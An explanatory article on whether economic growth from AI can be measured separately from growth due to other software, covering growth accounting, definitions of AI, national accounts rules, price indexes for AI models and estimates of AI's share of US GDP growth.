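# Can economic growth from AI be separated from growth caused by other software?

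## What it means to separate AI's growth from software's

Artificial intelligence (AI) can add to economic growth, the increase in the goods and services a country produces, in several ways. Companies spend money on building AI systems, workers who use those systems may produce more in an hour, and firms may invent new products with them. But AI reaches most businesses as software, often inside programs they already had. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that national statistics have no separate entry for AI, so its effects are counted with those of software, computing equipment and data. Measuring what AI has done for growth therefore requires separating its effects from those of ordinary programs, which had been raising output for decades when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Interest in the problem has grown since US productivity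 growth picked up. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, estimates that it rose from about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s to about 2.2 percent since mid-2022.

### Output, hours and capital

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's production, is the value of everything produced there in a period, minus the goods and services that businesses used up to produce it. Real GDP growth is the growth in GDP after statisticians remove the effect of price changes.

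Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, excludes GDP growth that comes simply from working longer. It rises for two main reasons. One is *capital deepening*, which is growth in capital per hour worked. Capital here means the buildings, machines and software that businesses own and use for more than a year. The other is that firms get more output from the same hours and capital, through better methods, organisation or technology. Economists measure this second source as total factor productivity (TFP) growth, the part of output growth left after subtracting growth in measured inputs.

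Growth accounting puts these pieces into one equation. Output growth equals the growth of capital times capital's share of income, plus the growth of hours times labour's share, plus TFP growth. The two shares add up to one, so subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives:

**labour productivity growth = (capital's income share × capital deepening) + TFP growth**

Capital's income share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. It serves as the weight because, in competitive markets where doubling all inputs doubles output, each input earns what it adds to production. When those conditions don't hold, the weights are wrong, and the error ends up in TFP.

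Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income, capital per hour grows by 3 percent in a year, and output per hour grows by 2 percent. Capital deepening contributes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points, and the remaining 0.8 is TFP growth. Official figures have one more term. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) put labour productivity growth in the US private nonfarm business sector at 2.2 percent for 2025, of which capital contributed 0.9 points, TFP 0.8, and changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce 0.4. (The parts fall short of the total because of rounding.)

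Economists can also split the capital term by type of asset, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its measure of capital from separate asset categories and weights each by the income it earns. In the invented economy above, if software earns 6 percentage points of capital's 40 percent share of income, and software per hour grows by 10 percent, then software contributes 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 percentage points of growth, half of the capital term. Finding AI's part of that 0.6 would require AI's own income share and growth rate, which official statistics don't provide.

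Even those two numbers would not be enough to separate AI's contribution, because AI can raise productivity through either term of the equation. When a firm buys a long-term licence for an AI program, it adds to its software capital, and the gain appears under capital deepening. If the firm gets the same help from free open-source code, statisticians have no purchase to count, so the gain appears in TFP, along with the effects of better management and measurement error. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note, that gains from AI may be misclassified for this sort of reason.

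### Written rules and learned rules

Chess gives a clear example of the technical difference between AI and other software. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) describes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People wrote all of Deep Blue's chess knowledge into its code, including the rules of the game and grandmasters' advice on which moves and countermoves were good.

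In machine learning, developers instead assemble training data and run a learning algorithm on it. The algorithm produces a model, a large set of numbers that captures patterns in the data, and the developers build a program around that model. Users then feed in their own data and get an output. A chess program made this way learns the rules and the good moves from examples. The method also made it possible to automate tasks such as recognising faces, which people do without effort but nobody had managed to write adequate rules for.

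This difference gives three working categories:

- **Ordinary software** runs on rules written out in code, with no model learned from data, whoever or whatever wrote the code.
- **Predictive AI** covers machine-learning systems that classify, rank or forecast, such as fraud detectors and demand forecasts. Businesses were using it well before 2022.
- **Generative AI** covers models that produce text, code or images, in wide use since late 2022.

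Others draw the line between AI and other software differently. Bontadini and colleagues themselves count Deep Blue as an older, "handcrafted" type of AI. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts, defines AI by a program's ability to recognise, reason, communicate and predict in ways that emulate people. A hand-written chess program could meet this definition.

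The EU needs a boundary for a different reason, to decide which products its AI Act covers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude standard spreadsheets without AI features and traditional chess programs, which search through possible moves and score positions by fixed formulas. These exclusions match the division between written and learned rules, but some of the Commission's other classifications do not. It counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they ran on knowledge that doctors had spelled out, and it excludes some methods that learn from data, such as logistic regression, a statistical technique for estimating the probability of an outcome. The Commission treats many years of settled use as one sign that a system does only "basic data processing". The campaign group ICCL objected in *AI system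 definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the length of use should be irrelevant.

The objection is a serious one for anyone measuring growth. If a technique stops counting as AI once it becomes familiar, the same fraud detector can be classed as AI in one decade and ordinary software in the next, even if its code hasn't changed. AI's measured contribution to growth would then shrink as the technology matured.

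### Three products on the border

Even an agreed definition is hard to apply to actual products. According to a United Nations guidance note on AI in the national accounts, AI is often embedded in other technologies. Three common cases show the difficulty.

A recommendation engine that an online shop installed in the 2010s is predictive AI if it learns from customers' behaviour. The UN draft lists personalised recommendations among the things AI makes possible. But the European Commission notes that programs with fixed rules can make recommendations too, so an analyst would have to check how each engine works to classify it.

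In an office suite with an AI assistant, the word processor and spreadsheet run on written rules, while the assistant runs on a generative model. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) gives Microsoft 365 Copilot as an example of AI built into software that people already use at work. When a vendor raises the price of the whole package, the invoice may not show how much of the increase pays for the assistant. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, suggests that added AI features may explain part of the recent rise in software prices.

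AI can also write ordinary software, such as an invoicing tool that follows fixed rules and contains no AI model. The Austrian university IT:U reported in *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code* that the AI-assisted share of new US code rose from about 5 percent in 2022 to nearly 30 percent in the last quarter of 2024. The underlying study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), used a model trained to detect AI-written passages in more than 30 million Python code contributions, rather than surveying programmers, whose answers may be inaccurate.

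An analyst can sort software products by how they work, when they appeared or how they were made. A hypothetical firm now spends $10 million a year on software. It has paid $3 million a year since 2015 for a recommendation engine that uses machine learning. Its office suite cost $4 million a year until 2022 and costs $5 million now that it includes an AI assistant. In 2025 the firm began paying $2 million a year for an invoicing program that an AI tool coded. People coded the other two products.

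| Product | Spending now | AI by how it works | AI by date (spending above the 2022 level) | AI by how the code was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation engine | $3m | $3m | $0 | $0 |
| Office suite with assistant | $5m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Invoicing program coded by AI | $2m | $0 | $2m | $2m |
| **Total** | **$10m** | **$4m** | **$3m** | **$2m** |

The totals differ by a factor of two, and counting the whole office suite as AI because it contains a model would raise the "how it works" figure to $8 million. The definitions rank in a different order when the analyst measures growth. Since 2022 the firm's AI spending has risen by $1 million if AI is defined by how the products work, $2 million if it is defined by how the code was made, and $3 million if it is defined by date. The recommendation engine is the largest AI item under the "how it works" definition, but it adds nothing to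 growth because the firm was already paying for it.

Sorting by date is attractive because it doesn't require examining the products themselves. Soto and colleagues describe a version for spending on computer equipment, which extends the trend from before 2023 and counts anything above it as the AI buildout. They add that the method becomes less reliable over time, because unrelated changes also push spending away from the old trend. The method also misses almost all predictive AI, which was already part of that trend. An estimate made this way can therefore differ from one that covers all machine learning without either being wrong.

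### Spending, accounting and counterfactuals

"How much growth comes from AI?" can mean at least three different things, which people often confuse in public discussion. In *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Estevão (2026) reports that US investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 16.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, then adds, "Stripped of AI, GDP would have been markedly weaker." The investment figure covers spending on office computers and ordinary programs as well as AI, whereas the quoted sentence is about what GDP would have been without AI.

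**The spending question** asks how much the money spent on AI adds to GDP. One way to calculate GDP is to add consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtract imports. A new data centre adds to investment in the quarters when builders put it up and fill it with servers, even if no one ever does useful work with it. But if a company buys $1 million of servers from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. Soto and colleagues find that imports of computers and parts offset much of the gross investment in the quarters when those imports jumped.

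**The accounting question** is how many points of productivity growth belong to AI in a breakdown like the equation above. This counts what AI helps to produce once it is in use. According to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *Social Savings As A Measure Of The Contribution Of A New Technology*, growth accounting is the usual way to judge what a new technology has meant for growth. It describes what happened, but can mislead about causes. If AI raises TFP, existing machines and buildings earn more, so firms buy more of them. The growth from those purchases counts as capital deepening, even though AI caused it. The breakdown can also overstate AI's effect. If firms pay for AI by cancelling other investments, it includes what AI contributed but doesn't subtract what the cancelled projects would have contributed.

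**The counterfactual question** is how much lower growth would have been without AI. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so economists have to estimate it from a model or from a comparison with people, firms or places that AI affected less.

A calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman shows how far apart the answers can be. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg 2025, in *Fortune*) reports his finding that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. Excluding that category, growth was 0.1 percent at an annual rate. This answers the spending question, though for a category wider than AI. Furman also considered what would have happened without the AI boom. Interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other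 sectors would have grown faster, which "in very rough terms" might have replaced about half of what the boom added. If actual growth is set at 100, subtracting the category leaves 8, while Furman's guess implies roughly 54 for an economy without the boom.

A counterfactual also has to include what would have replaced AI. A retailer might spend $1 million on a generative AI system for customer service and produce $1.5 million more as a result. If it would otherwise have left the money unspent, AI's contribution is $1.5 million. But if it would have spent the money on ordinary software, with scripted menus and a searchable help page, and produced $1.1 million more, AI added only $0.4 million. Both figures are correct measures of what AI added, but only the smaller one separates AI from other software.

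Economic historians faced the same problem with railways. To measure what railways had contributed, some of them estimated how much more it would have cost to move the same freight by canal and wagon, and called the difference a social saving. This measures only how much better railways were than the next best way of moving goods. Comparing them with no transport at all would make them look indispensable.

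The choice of alternative matters even more for a whole economy, because the programmers, chips and electricity that go into AI would otherwise have been used for ordinary software and other things. "Without AI" might also mean only without generative AI, with fraud detectors and recommendation engines still running. Even a precise estimate has no definite meaning unless it specifies which AI is removed and how those resources would have been used instead.

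### A general-purpose technology

Many economists expect AI to have large effects because they regard it as a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity or the computer. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, leads to further inventions and keeps improving, so it can lift productivity growth for decades, whereas an ordinary invention gives one boost that fades. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence of all three features in generative AI. Estimates of how widely AI has spread vary, however. The Census Bureau found that about 17 percent of US firms used some form of AI in March 2026, against 88 percent in a McKinsey survey that leans heavily towards large corporations. General-purpose technologies can also add very little to growth at first. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth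 between 1760 and 1800, because steam engines were still a small part of the economy, and 0.29 points by 1830–60. They expect AI to raise productivity growth sooner, since software already has a much larger share of output than steam had then. AI's contribution is harder to separate from that of other software because some of the inventions AI leads to are new and better pieces of ordinary software.

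Researchers have tried to separate AI's contribution to growth from that of other software in several ways. Some use the national accounts to count AI investment or break productivity growth into its parts. Others compare periods, industries and firms that differ in their use of AI. Still others measure gains in experiments on single tasks and scale them up to the whole economy.

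## How national accounts record and price AI

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, publishes no figure for AI. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by three BEA staff (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), does not treat AI as a type of asset, but explains that developing and using it leads businesses to invest in research, software and chips. The accounts therefore record AI spending under other headings, depending on who pays, on what terms and for how long.

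The heading matters because investment adds to GDP directly. Investment covers purchases that a business expects to use for more than a year. Purchases it uses up sooner, such as a bakery's flour, are *intermediate consumption*. A business's output minus its intermediate consumption is its *value added*, and GDP is the sum of all producers' value added.

### Four ways to pay for AI

Highfill and colleagues describe a hypothetical telecommunications company whose own staff develop an AI application for customer service. The research behind the AI is worth $50 and the finished program another $50. The company sells neither, but BEA counts the research as investment in research and development (R&D) and the program as investment in *own-account software*, which is software a business makes for its own use. GDP rises by $100. An AI developer that trains a model and then sells access to it is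 also creating an asset for its own use, so its training costs can enter GDP in the same way.

Bontadini and colleagues note that the United States counts software spending during research as R&D, whereas European countries count it as software. Comparing only software investment would therefore miss more of the AI development in the United States than in Europe.

If the telecommunications company instead pays a software firm $100 to build the application, BEA records $100 of investment in software. The software firm spends $20 on rent, electricity and other inputs, so it adds $80 of value and its suppliers add the other $20. A licence for a finished program also counts as investment if it runs for more than a year. The United Nations draft chapter on digitalisation extends this, for practical reasons, to one-year licences that renew automatically. How a program enters GDP can therefore depend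 on the contract rather than the technology, since an AI assistant counts as an investment under a renewing annual licence but as a purchased service if the company pays month by month.

Spending on a short-term AI licence counts as intermediate consumption. Highfill and colleagues imagine a software firm that pays $25 to use an AI code generator for three months and uses it to write a program that sells for $100. The AI provider adds $25 of value, the software firm adds $75, and GDP is $100. If the licence had run for two years, the $25 would have counted as investment, the software firm's value added would have been $100, and GDP would have been $125.

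Highfill and colleagues warn against treating the $25 as AI's share of the finished program. If the code generator made the programmers faster, the gain is part of the software firm's profits, and the accounts can't separate it from anything else that raised those profits.

Much cloud AI resembles the three-month licence. A business sends documents or questions to a model in the provider's data centre and pays for the amount of text the model processes. The business owns nothing afterwards, so its payments are intermediate consumption.

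AI is even harder to identify in the accounts when it comes free with something else. When a vendor adds an assistant to an office suite without raising the price, statisticians have no new payment to record. AI built into machines raises the same problem. *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, a guidance note for the international rules from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, gives the example of a self-driving tractor. The farmer buys one machine, which statisticians record as a tractor. The AI remains an asset of the company that owns it and installs it in tractors.

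These gaps carry over into US productivity statistics. Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond write in *AI and the rise of software investment* (2026) that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) captures AI use "implicitly", by measuring the software that businesses use in production. BLS divides software into prepackaged, custom and own-account, and each category mixes AI with ordinary programs. *Productivity and Super Intelligence*, a BLS web page updated in October 2026, repeats the statement with "Super Intelligence" as the new name for AI.

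Maharaj and colleagues suggest that the rapid growth of software investment between 2021 and 2024 may be one sign of rising AI use. They point to the publishing industry, which includes software publishers. Its investment in prepackaged and own-account software more than doubled in 2022. That increase is weak evidence about generative AI, because ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. Software publishers may also have been building AI rather than using it, or investing in software without AI.

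### What the 2025 rules change

Countries compile their national accounts under a common set of rules, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The 2008 edition doesn't mention AI. For the 2025 edition, a guidance note recommends a class called "computer software including AI systems", with an "of which" line for AI. A country that followed this would publish its total investment in software and how much of it was AI, officially separating AI from other software for the first time.

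The AI line would still give only a partial figure. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts presents it as an option for countries that find the distinction useful, and restricts it to programs, so chips and data centres are recorded elsewhere. It also recommends excluding the cost of training data from the value of AI that a company builds for itself, because that cost belongs under data and would otherwise be counted twice. The recorded value of a system can therefore depend on whether the company keeps it or sells it. Suppose a company spends $60 million on staff and computing and $40 million on training data. If it keeps the system for its own use, the accounts show $60 million of AI and $40 million of data. If it sells the system at cost, the price includes the data, and the accounts may show $100 million of AI.

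Data becomes a separate asset under the new rules. The United Nations draft defines it as information recorded and organised in digital form that brings an economic benefit in production. Most companies produce their own data, which statisticians value at its production cost. Bontadini and colleagues object that cost is a poor guide to the value of training data. A dataset of little use in 2018 could be very valuable in 2025 because models had become able to learn from it, even though no one had spent more on it.

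Under the draft's rules on cloud computing, a company that has a long-term contract for a dedicated server in someone else's data centre, and bears the risk of operating it, counts as the server's owner, and the server counts as the company's investment. A software licence of more than a year is also the user's asset, even when the program runs in the cloud. Neither rule covers the usual way of buying AI, which is to pay per use with no long-term contract and no share of the risk.

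The location of cloud services is also hard to establish. If a German company uses a model that runs in an Irish data centre, the service is an Irish export and a German import. But providers move work between data centres as demand changes. According to Bontadini and colleagues, international guidance from October 2025 recommends following the payments instead, because neither users nor statisticians can reliably tell where the computing happens.

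Countries are only beginning to apply the new edition, and the United Nations has so far released only a pre-edited version. *Introduction to the 2025 System of National Accounts (2025 SNA)* (2026), a course outline from the UN's statistical institute for Asia and the Pacific (UN SIAP), reports that further guidance on implementation is still being developed. Some countries started early on particular parts. Statistics Canada has worked on estimates of data assets since 2019, according to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025). The rest could be slow, judging by what happened with R&D. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) points out that decades passed between the first proposals to count R&D as investment and the change itself.

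### How renting AI hides its use

Because pay-per-use AI is intermediate consumption, industries that use a lot of it can look as if they have invested in none. For example, a hypothetical insurance company produces $10 million of services a year and buys $4 million of inputs. It then starts using an AI system to process claims, and its output rises to $11.5 million with the same staff working the same hours. The company may have bought the system in an earlier year, or it may rent the same system for $1 million a year. For simplicity, the example leaves out the provider's own costs.

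| $ million a year | Before AI | Owns the AI | Rents the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's output | 10.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Insurer's intermediate consumption | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| **Insurer's value added** | **6.0** | **7.5** | **6.5** |
| AI provider's value added | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Both companies together** | **6.0** | **7.5** | **7.5** |

The insurer's value added per hour rises by 25 percent if it owns the system but by only 8 percent if it rents, even though the technology and the extra output are the same. When the insurer rents, $1 million of value added is recorded in the provider's industry instead, which makes AI look more concentrated among technology companies than it is. An economist who compares insurers with software companies to see where AI has raised labour productivity would underestimate its effect on insurance.

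Bontadini and colleagues call the rented system *shadow capital* because the insurer uses it like a machine of its own, but the accounts list it only as the provider's. They argue that this also distorts measured TFP. Renting lowers the insurer's value added, which reduces measured TFP, but it also leaves out an input the insurer uses, which raises it. They expect the first effect to be larger while spending on cloud AI is growing fast. In the insurance example, however, the two effects cancel. If the insurer owns the system, $1 million of the $1.5 million gain counts as capital's contribution and $0.5 million as TFP. If it rents, value added rises by $0.5 million with no extra capital, so the TFP gain is again $0.5 million. The error in labour productivity is therefore better established than any error in TFP.

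Some payments for cloud AI ought to count as investment even under existing rules. A bank that rents computing power to adapt a model to its own documents gains an asset it can use for years. Bontadini and colleagues say statisticians should add the rental cost to the bank's own-account software, but to do so, statisticians would have to find out what each bank used its cloud services for.

The same researchers tried to correct the US figures by adding industries' cloud payments back to their income from capital. Outside the software-producing industries, the share of income going to digital capital rose appreciably and moved closer to the share within them. This is good evidence that industries use more digital capital than official figures show. It doesn't measure how much of that capital is AI, because the market data behind the correction don't separate AI from ordinary storage and computing.

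### How much of the software market is AI

Statisticians can't see what makes up the software category, but market research gives a rough idea. Bontadini and colleagues use it to break down worldwide software revenue in 2025, which they put at $1.24 trillion. Their paper is a preliminary draft from April 2026, marked not for quotation, so the figures may change.

| Type of software revenue, 2025 | $ billion | Share |
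|---|---|---|
| AI products, access to models, AI tools and the AI part of cloud computing | 72 | 6% |
| Extra charges for AI features in existing software | 110 | 9% |
| AI agents inside established business software | 24 | 2% |
| Everything else, with no separately identified AI | 1,034 | 83% |

The researchers estimate that the last row of the table includes $150–200 billion of predictive AI inside business software, which their sources don't report separately. Moving that amount into the AI rows would raise AI's share of the market from 17 percent to between 29 and 33 percent.

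These figures can't replace official statistics. The 83 percent is what remains after subtracting the other three estimates from the total, so any error in them changes it. The largest of the three, $110 billion, is based on an industry estimate that AI features take up about 9 percent of IT budgets. The table also covers revenue, much of which comes from businesses that use the software as an intermediate input, so adding it all to GDP would count some production twice.

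### Prices and real output

Even a complete record of AI spending wouldn't show how fast AI output is growing. Spending can rise because buyers get more or because they pay more for the same thing. To tell these apart, statisticians divide spending by a *deflator*, an index of prices:

**real growth = (1 + spending growth) ÷ (1 + price change) − 1**

Changes in quality make software prices hard to measure. If a program does twice as much this year for the same subscription fee, its price per unit of useful work has halved. A deflator based on the fee alone shows no change, so real output appears flat despite the improvement. If the fee rises to pay for new AI features that the deflator doesn't account for, the whole increase counts as inflation.

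Statisticians have two main ways to account for quality when they measure prices. They can follow the price of an identical product over time, or they can estimate what buyers pay for particular features, such as a computer's memory, and adjust prices when those features change. The second approach, *hedonic adjustment*, works best when products have a stable list of measurable features. Bontadini and colleagues think it suits AI poorly, because models often improve in jumps that no such list captures. BEA does adjust its price index for prepackaged software for quality, but the draft concludes that official indexes miss some improvement even in ordinary programs. For AI, Highfill and colleagues say BEA would probably need private price data until government agencies collect their own.

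Bontadini and colleagues built an experimental price index for leading AI models. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. For each model, the researchers averaged the launch prices of a million tokens sent to the model and a million tokens it produced. The index starts from OpenAI's GPT-4, whose average price was $45 in March 2023. The researchers divided each model's price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge.

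Posted prices fell by 24.5 percent a year up to March 2026, and capability-adjusted prices fell by 38.5 percent. These estimates rest on only 19 model launches and are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 46 percent annual fall to a 6 percent rise for posted prices, and from a 56 percent fall to a 14 percent fall for adjusted prices. The researchers also gave six expensive launches a quarter of the normal weight and left out two models, one very cheap and one very expensive, and these choices matter in so small a sample.

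The capability adjustment also depends on how the index is scaled. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Dividing price by score therefore treats GPT-5 as providing 15 percent more service per token. If Epoch AI had set the same two models at 30 and 50, the difference would have been 67 percent, with no change in what either model can do. The draft also reports that the price fell to $21 per million tokens, or about $8 after adjustment, but in its own data the model that cost $21 has an adjusted price of about $11. Haskel (2026), in *Our AI work*, a research page by one of the draft's authors, gives the quality-adjusted fall as 30 percent rather than 38.5 percent.

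Korinek and McKelvey find a much steeper decline because they track the cheapest available model at each level of test performance, rather than the newest models. Their prices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. The price of a token at constant performance fell by about 97 percent a year, but the length of models' answers grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, which offset some of the saving. After adjusting for this, they find a decline of 94 percent a year.

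The choice of deflator can matter more than the spending data. Suppose that spending on AI services rises by 50 percent in a year:

| Deflator | Price change | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| Flat prices | 0% | 50% |
| Posted prices of leading models | −24.5% | 99% |
| Capability-adjusted prices of leading models | −38.5% | 144% |
| Cheapest model at constant performance | −94% | 2,400% |

Even within a single method, the 144 percent figure could be anywhere from about 74 to 242 percent, given the confidence interval for capability-adjusted prices. The more appropriate method depends on how businesses buy AI. A company that needs the same simple summaries every year can keep switching to cheaper models, so its costs may fall almost as fast as Korinek and McKelvey estimate. Costs fall much less for a company that always pays for the newest model.

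A poor deflator distorts real GDP when the AI is an investment, an export or a household purchase, but not when a business rents it as an intermediate input. In the rental case, missing a price fall understates the provider's real output and the customer's real inputs by the same amount. The two errors cancel in GDP, but the accounts attribute growth that came from the AI provider to the customer's industry.

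### An "AI GDP"

Korinek and McKelvey try to measure AI as a separate economy. They imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports labour and electricity from the rest of the United States. The island's GDP, which they call AI GDP, is the value of the AI services it sells and the models it trains, minus the value of its imports.

No official source reports the figures needed to measure AI GDP, so the researchers start from electricity. They estimate how much power US data centres use for AI, convert that into hours of chip use, and multiply by the chips' rental price. This gives $219 billion of AI computing in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023. Companies publish little about how they use this computing, so the researchers assume that half goes to training and research and half to serving users. They also assume that providers sell AI services for 1.5 times the cost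 of the computing. AI GDP in 2025 is then about $110 billion of model training plus $164 billion of services, minus $23 billion for electricity and labour, or roughly $250 billion.

In dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. After quality adjustment, AI production grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. AI GDP grew faster still, by about 2,600 percent a year, because the island's imports grew much more slowly than its output. In 2023 prices, AI GDP rose from $42 billion to $31 trillion in two years, which is about as much as the US economy produces in a year.

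The $31 trillion figure values the AI output of 2025 at the prices of 2023, when few buyers would have wanted so much of it. Nobody received benefits worth that much from AI in 2025, and the researchers don't claim that anyone did. The Conversable Economist blog post *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) objects that such adjustments measure improvements in what companies produce but don't directly measure what those improvements are worth to buyers. Extra speed and power may be much less valuable beyond a certain point. If a model already summarises insurance claims well enough, a more capable one may score higher on tests without making the summaries more useful.

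Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and add that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They calculate that if all the quality gains had passed straight into final output, real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and don't believe that current errors in measuring AI are large enough to change the headline figures materially. Their concern is with the future, when AI might replace human work rather than assist it and its growing capacity could add much more directly to GDP. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, run by the AI company Anthropic, but wrote the paper in his university and think-tank posts.)

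The $250 billion estimate is more useful for separating AI from other software, since it doesn't depend on test scores. But it leaves out productivity gains at businesses that use AI, and it depends on assumptions about chip rental prices and profit margins that outsiders can't check.

### Satellite accounts and new survey questions

Official statisticians could produce a better figure with a *satellite account*, a separate set of statistics that regroups the national accounts around a theme. BEA has such accounts for tourism and outdoor recreation, among others. It has estimated that in 2022 the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of US GDP and the digital economy 10 percent. Satellite accounts can overlap, so an AI account could include software that the digital economy account already covers.

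To build one, statisticians choose the relevant products from BEA's detailed tables, estimate how much of each product belongs to the theme, and add up the production by industry. The second step is difficult when the theme is AI. BEA's tables distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking, but Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) report in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that no product category consists only of AI. Statisticians would need other sources to estimate the AI share of chips, software, computer services and R&D.

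Highfill and colleagues find serious drawbacks in every candidate data source they review. Trade statistics combine AI chips with other chips. Company reports may not separate US production from production abroad. Occupation data can show how many data scientists work in the software industry, but data scientists also do work unrelated to AI. Private market research is expensive, and BEA generally prefers government data because more companies respond and the results are more representative.

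Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to start on AI satellite accounts now, while the sector is small, because the accounts take years to develop. Their estimate, which is based on computing, includes the electricity and chips that a free chatbot uses, whereas an account based on sales would miss the chatbot because its users pay nothing. To cover free services, the United Nations draft proposes an additional account that would show people's consumption of free digital platforms.

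New survey questions would fill some of the gaps, and the United States has already tried a few. In 2019 a survey of business R&D included questions about AI for the first time, and 2,590 companies reported spending on it. Another survey found that about 0.5 percent of private firms had sold AI technologies between 2016 and 2018. U.S. agencies haven't asked these questions consistently since, so the answers can't show a trend. Highfill and colleagues expect that adding new questions and using the results would take many years.

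The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts also wants business surveys to ask about AI. It believes companies could identify their AI spending if the questions described specific features, such as machine learning or the ability to work without human input. That seems realistic for a company that buys access to a model under a separate contract, but much less so for one that buys an office suite with a built-in assistant, because only the vendor could say how much of the price is for AI.

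## Counting AI investment in GDP growth

No official AI account exists yet, so analysts use the investment categories that statisticians already publish to estimate how much the AI boom adds to growth. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, attributes about a third of US growth in 2026 to AI. He chose the categories most closely tied to AI, added up their contributions to GDP growth, and subtracted imports.

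A category's contribution depends on its size and on how fast it grows:

**contribution to GDP growth ≈ share of GDP × real growth of the category**

If software investment makes up 2.5 percent of GDP and grows by 12 percent in real terms, it contributes 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. That is 15 percent of growth if GDP grows by 2 percent, but 60 percent if GDP grows by only 0.5 percent. A large share can therefore reflect slow growth in the rest of the economy.

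Such shares are unstable. Lichtenberg reported Jason Furman's calculation that technology investment made up 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The share was this high because growth was low. Official figures at the time showed GDP shrinking at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter and growing at 3.8 percent in the second, an average of 1.6 percent. In *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, Brown (2026) gives the revised rates as 0.1 and 4 percent, an average of about 2 percent. If technology's contribution had stayed the same, its share would have fallen to about 72 percent.

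### Choosing the categories

Furman counted all investment in information-processing equipment and software. Knightley considers the equipment category too broad because it includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers. The software category covers every program businesses invest in, from payroll systems to AI assistants.

People often drop these details when they repeat the numbers. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, attributes nearly 92 percent of growth to "AI investments". *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment rose by 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the same 37.4 percent as growth in "AI equipment spending".

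In January 2026, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used an even wider set of categories: hardware, software, data centres, and research and development (R&D). The national R&D total includes the cost of developing AI models, but also work such as drug development. According to *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026), these categories added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 points from similar categories in 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom. Gizmodo reports the St. Louis estimate as 39 percent of growth in the third quarter alone, but 0.97 points is 39 percent of the average growth over all three quarters, which was about 2.5 percent.

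Knightley prefers to count only computers and related equipment, software and data-centre buildings. He found that the broadest measure, which includes all information-processing equipment, accounted for 50 percent of GDP growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Computers and software alone accounted for 44 percent, or 36 percent after subtracting imports.

Even the narrow set includes ordinary office computers and programs. Knightley accepts this, but assumes that AI explains most of the recent *increase* in both. He lowers his estimate from 36 percent to about a third to allow for technology spending unrelated to AI. He chose this reduction by judgement rather than calculation, and he makes no other allowance for ordinary software and office computing.

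### Subtracting imports

GDP covers only domestic production, so analysts subtract the imported equipment that investment figures include. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) applied this correction to the same broad category that Furman used. It cut technology's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The corrected contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. The economists put the average contribution over the nine months at around 20 percent of growth, although their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15 percent.

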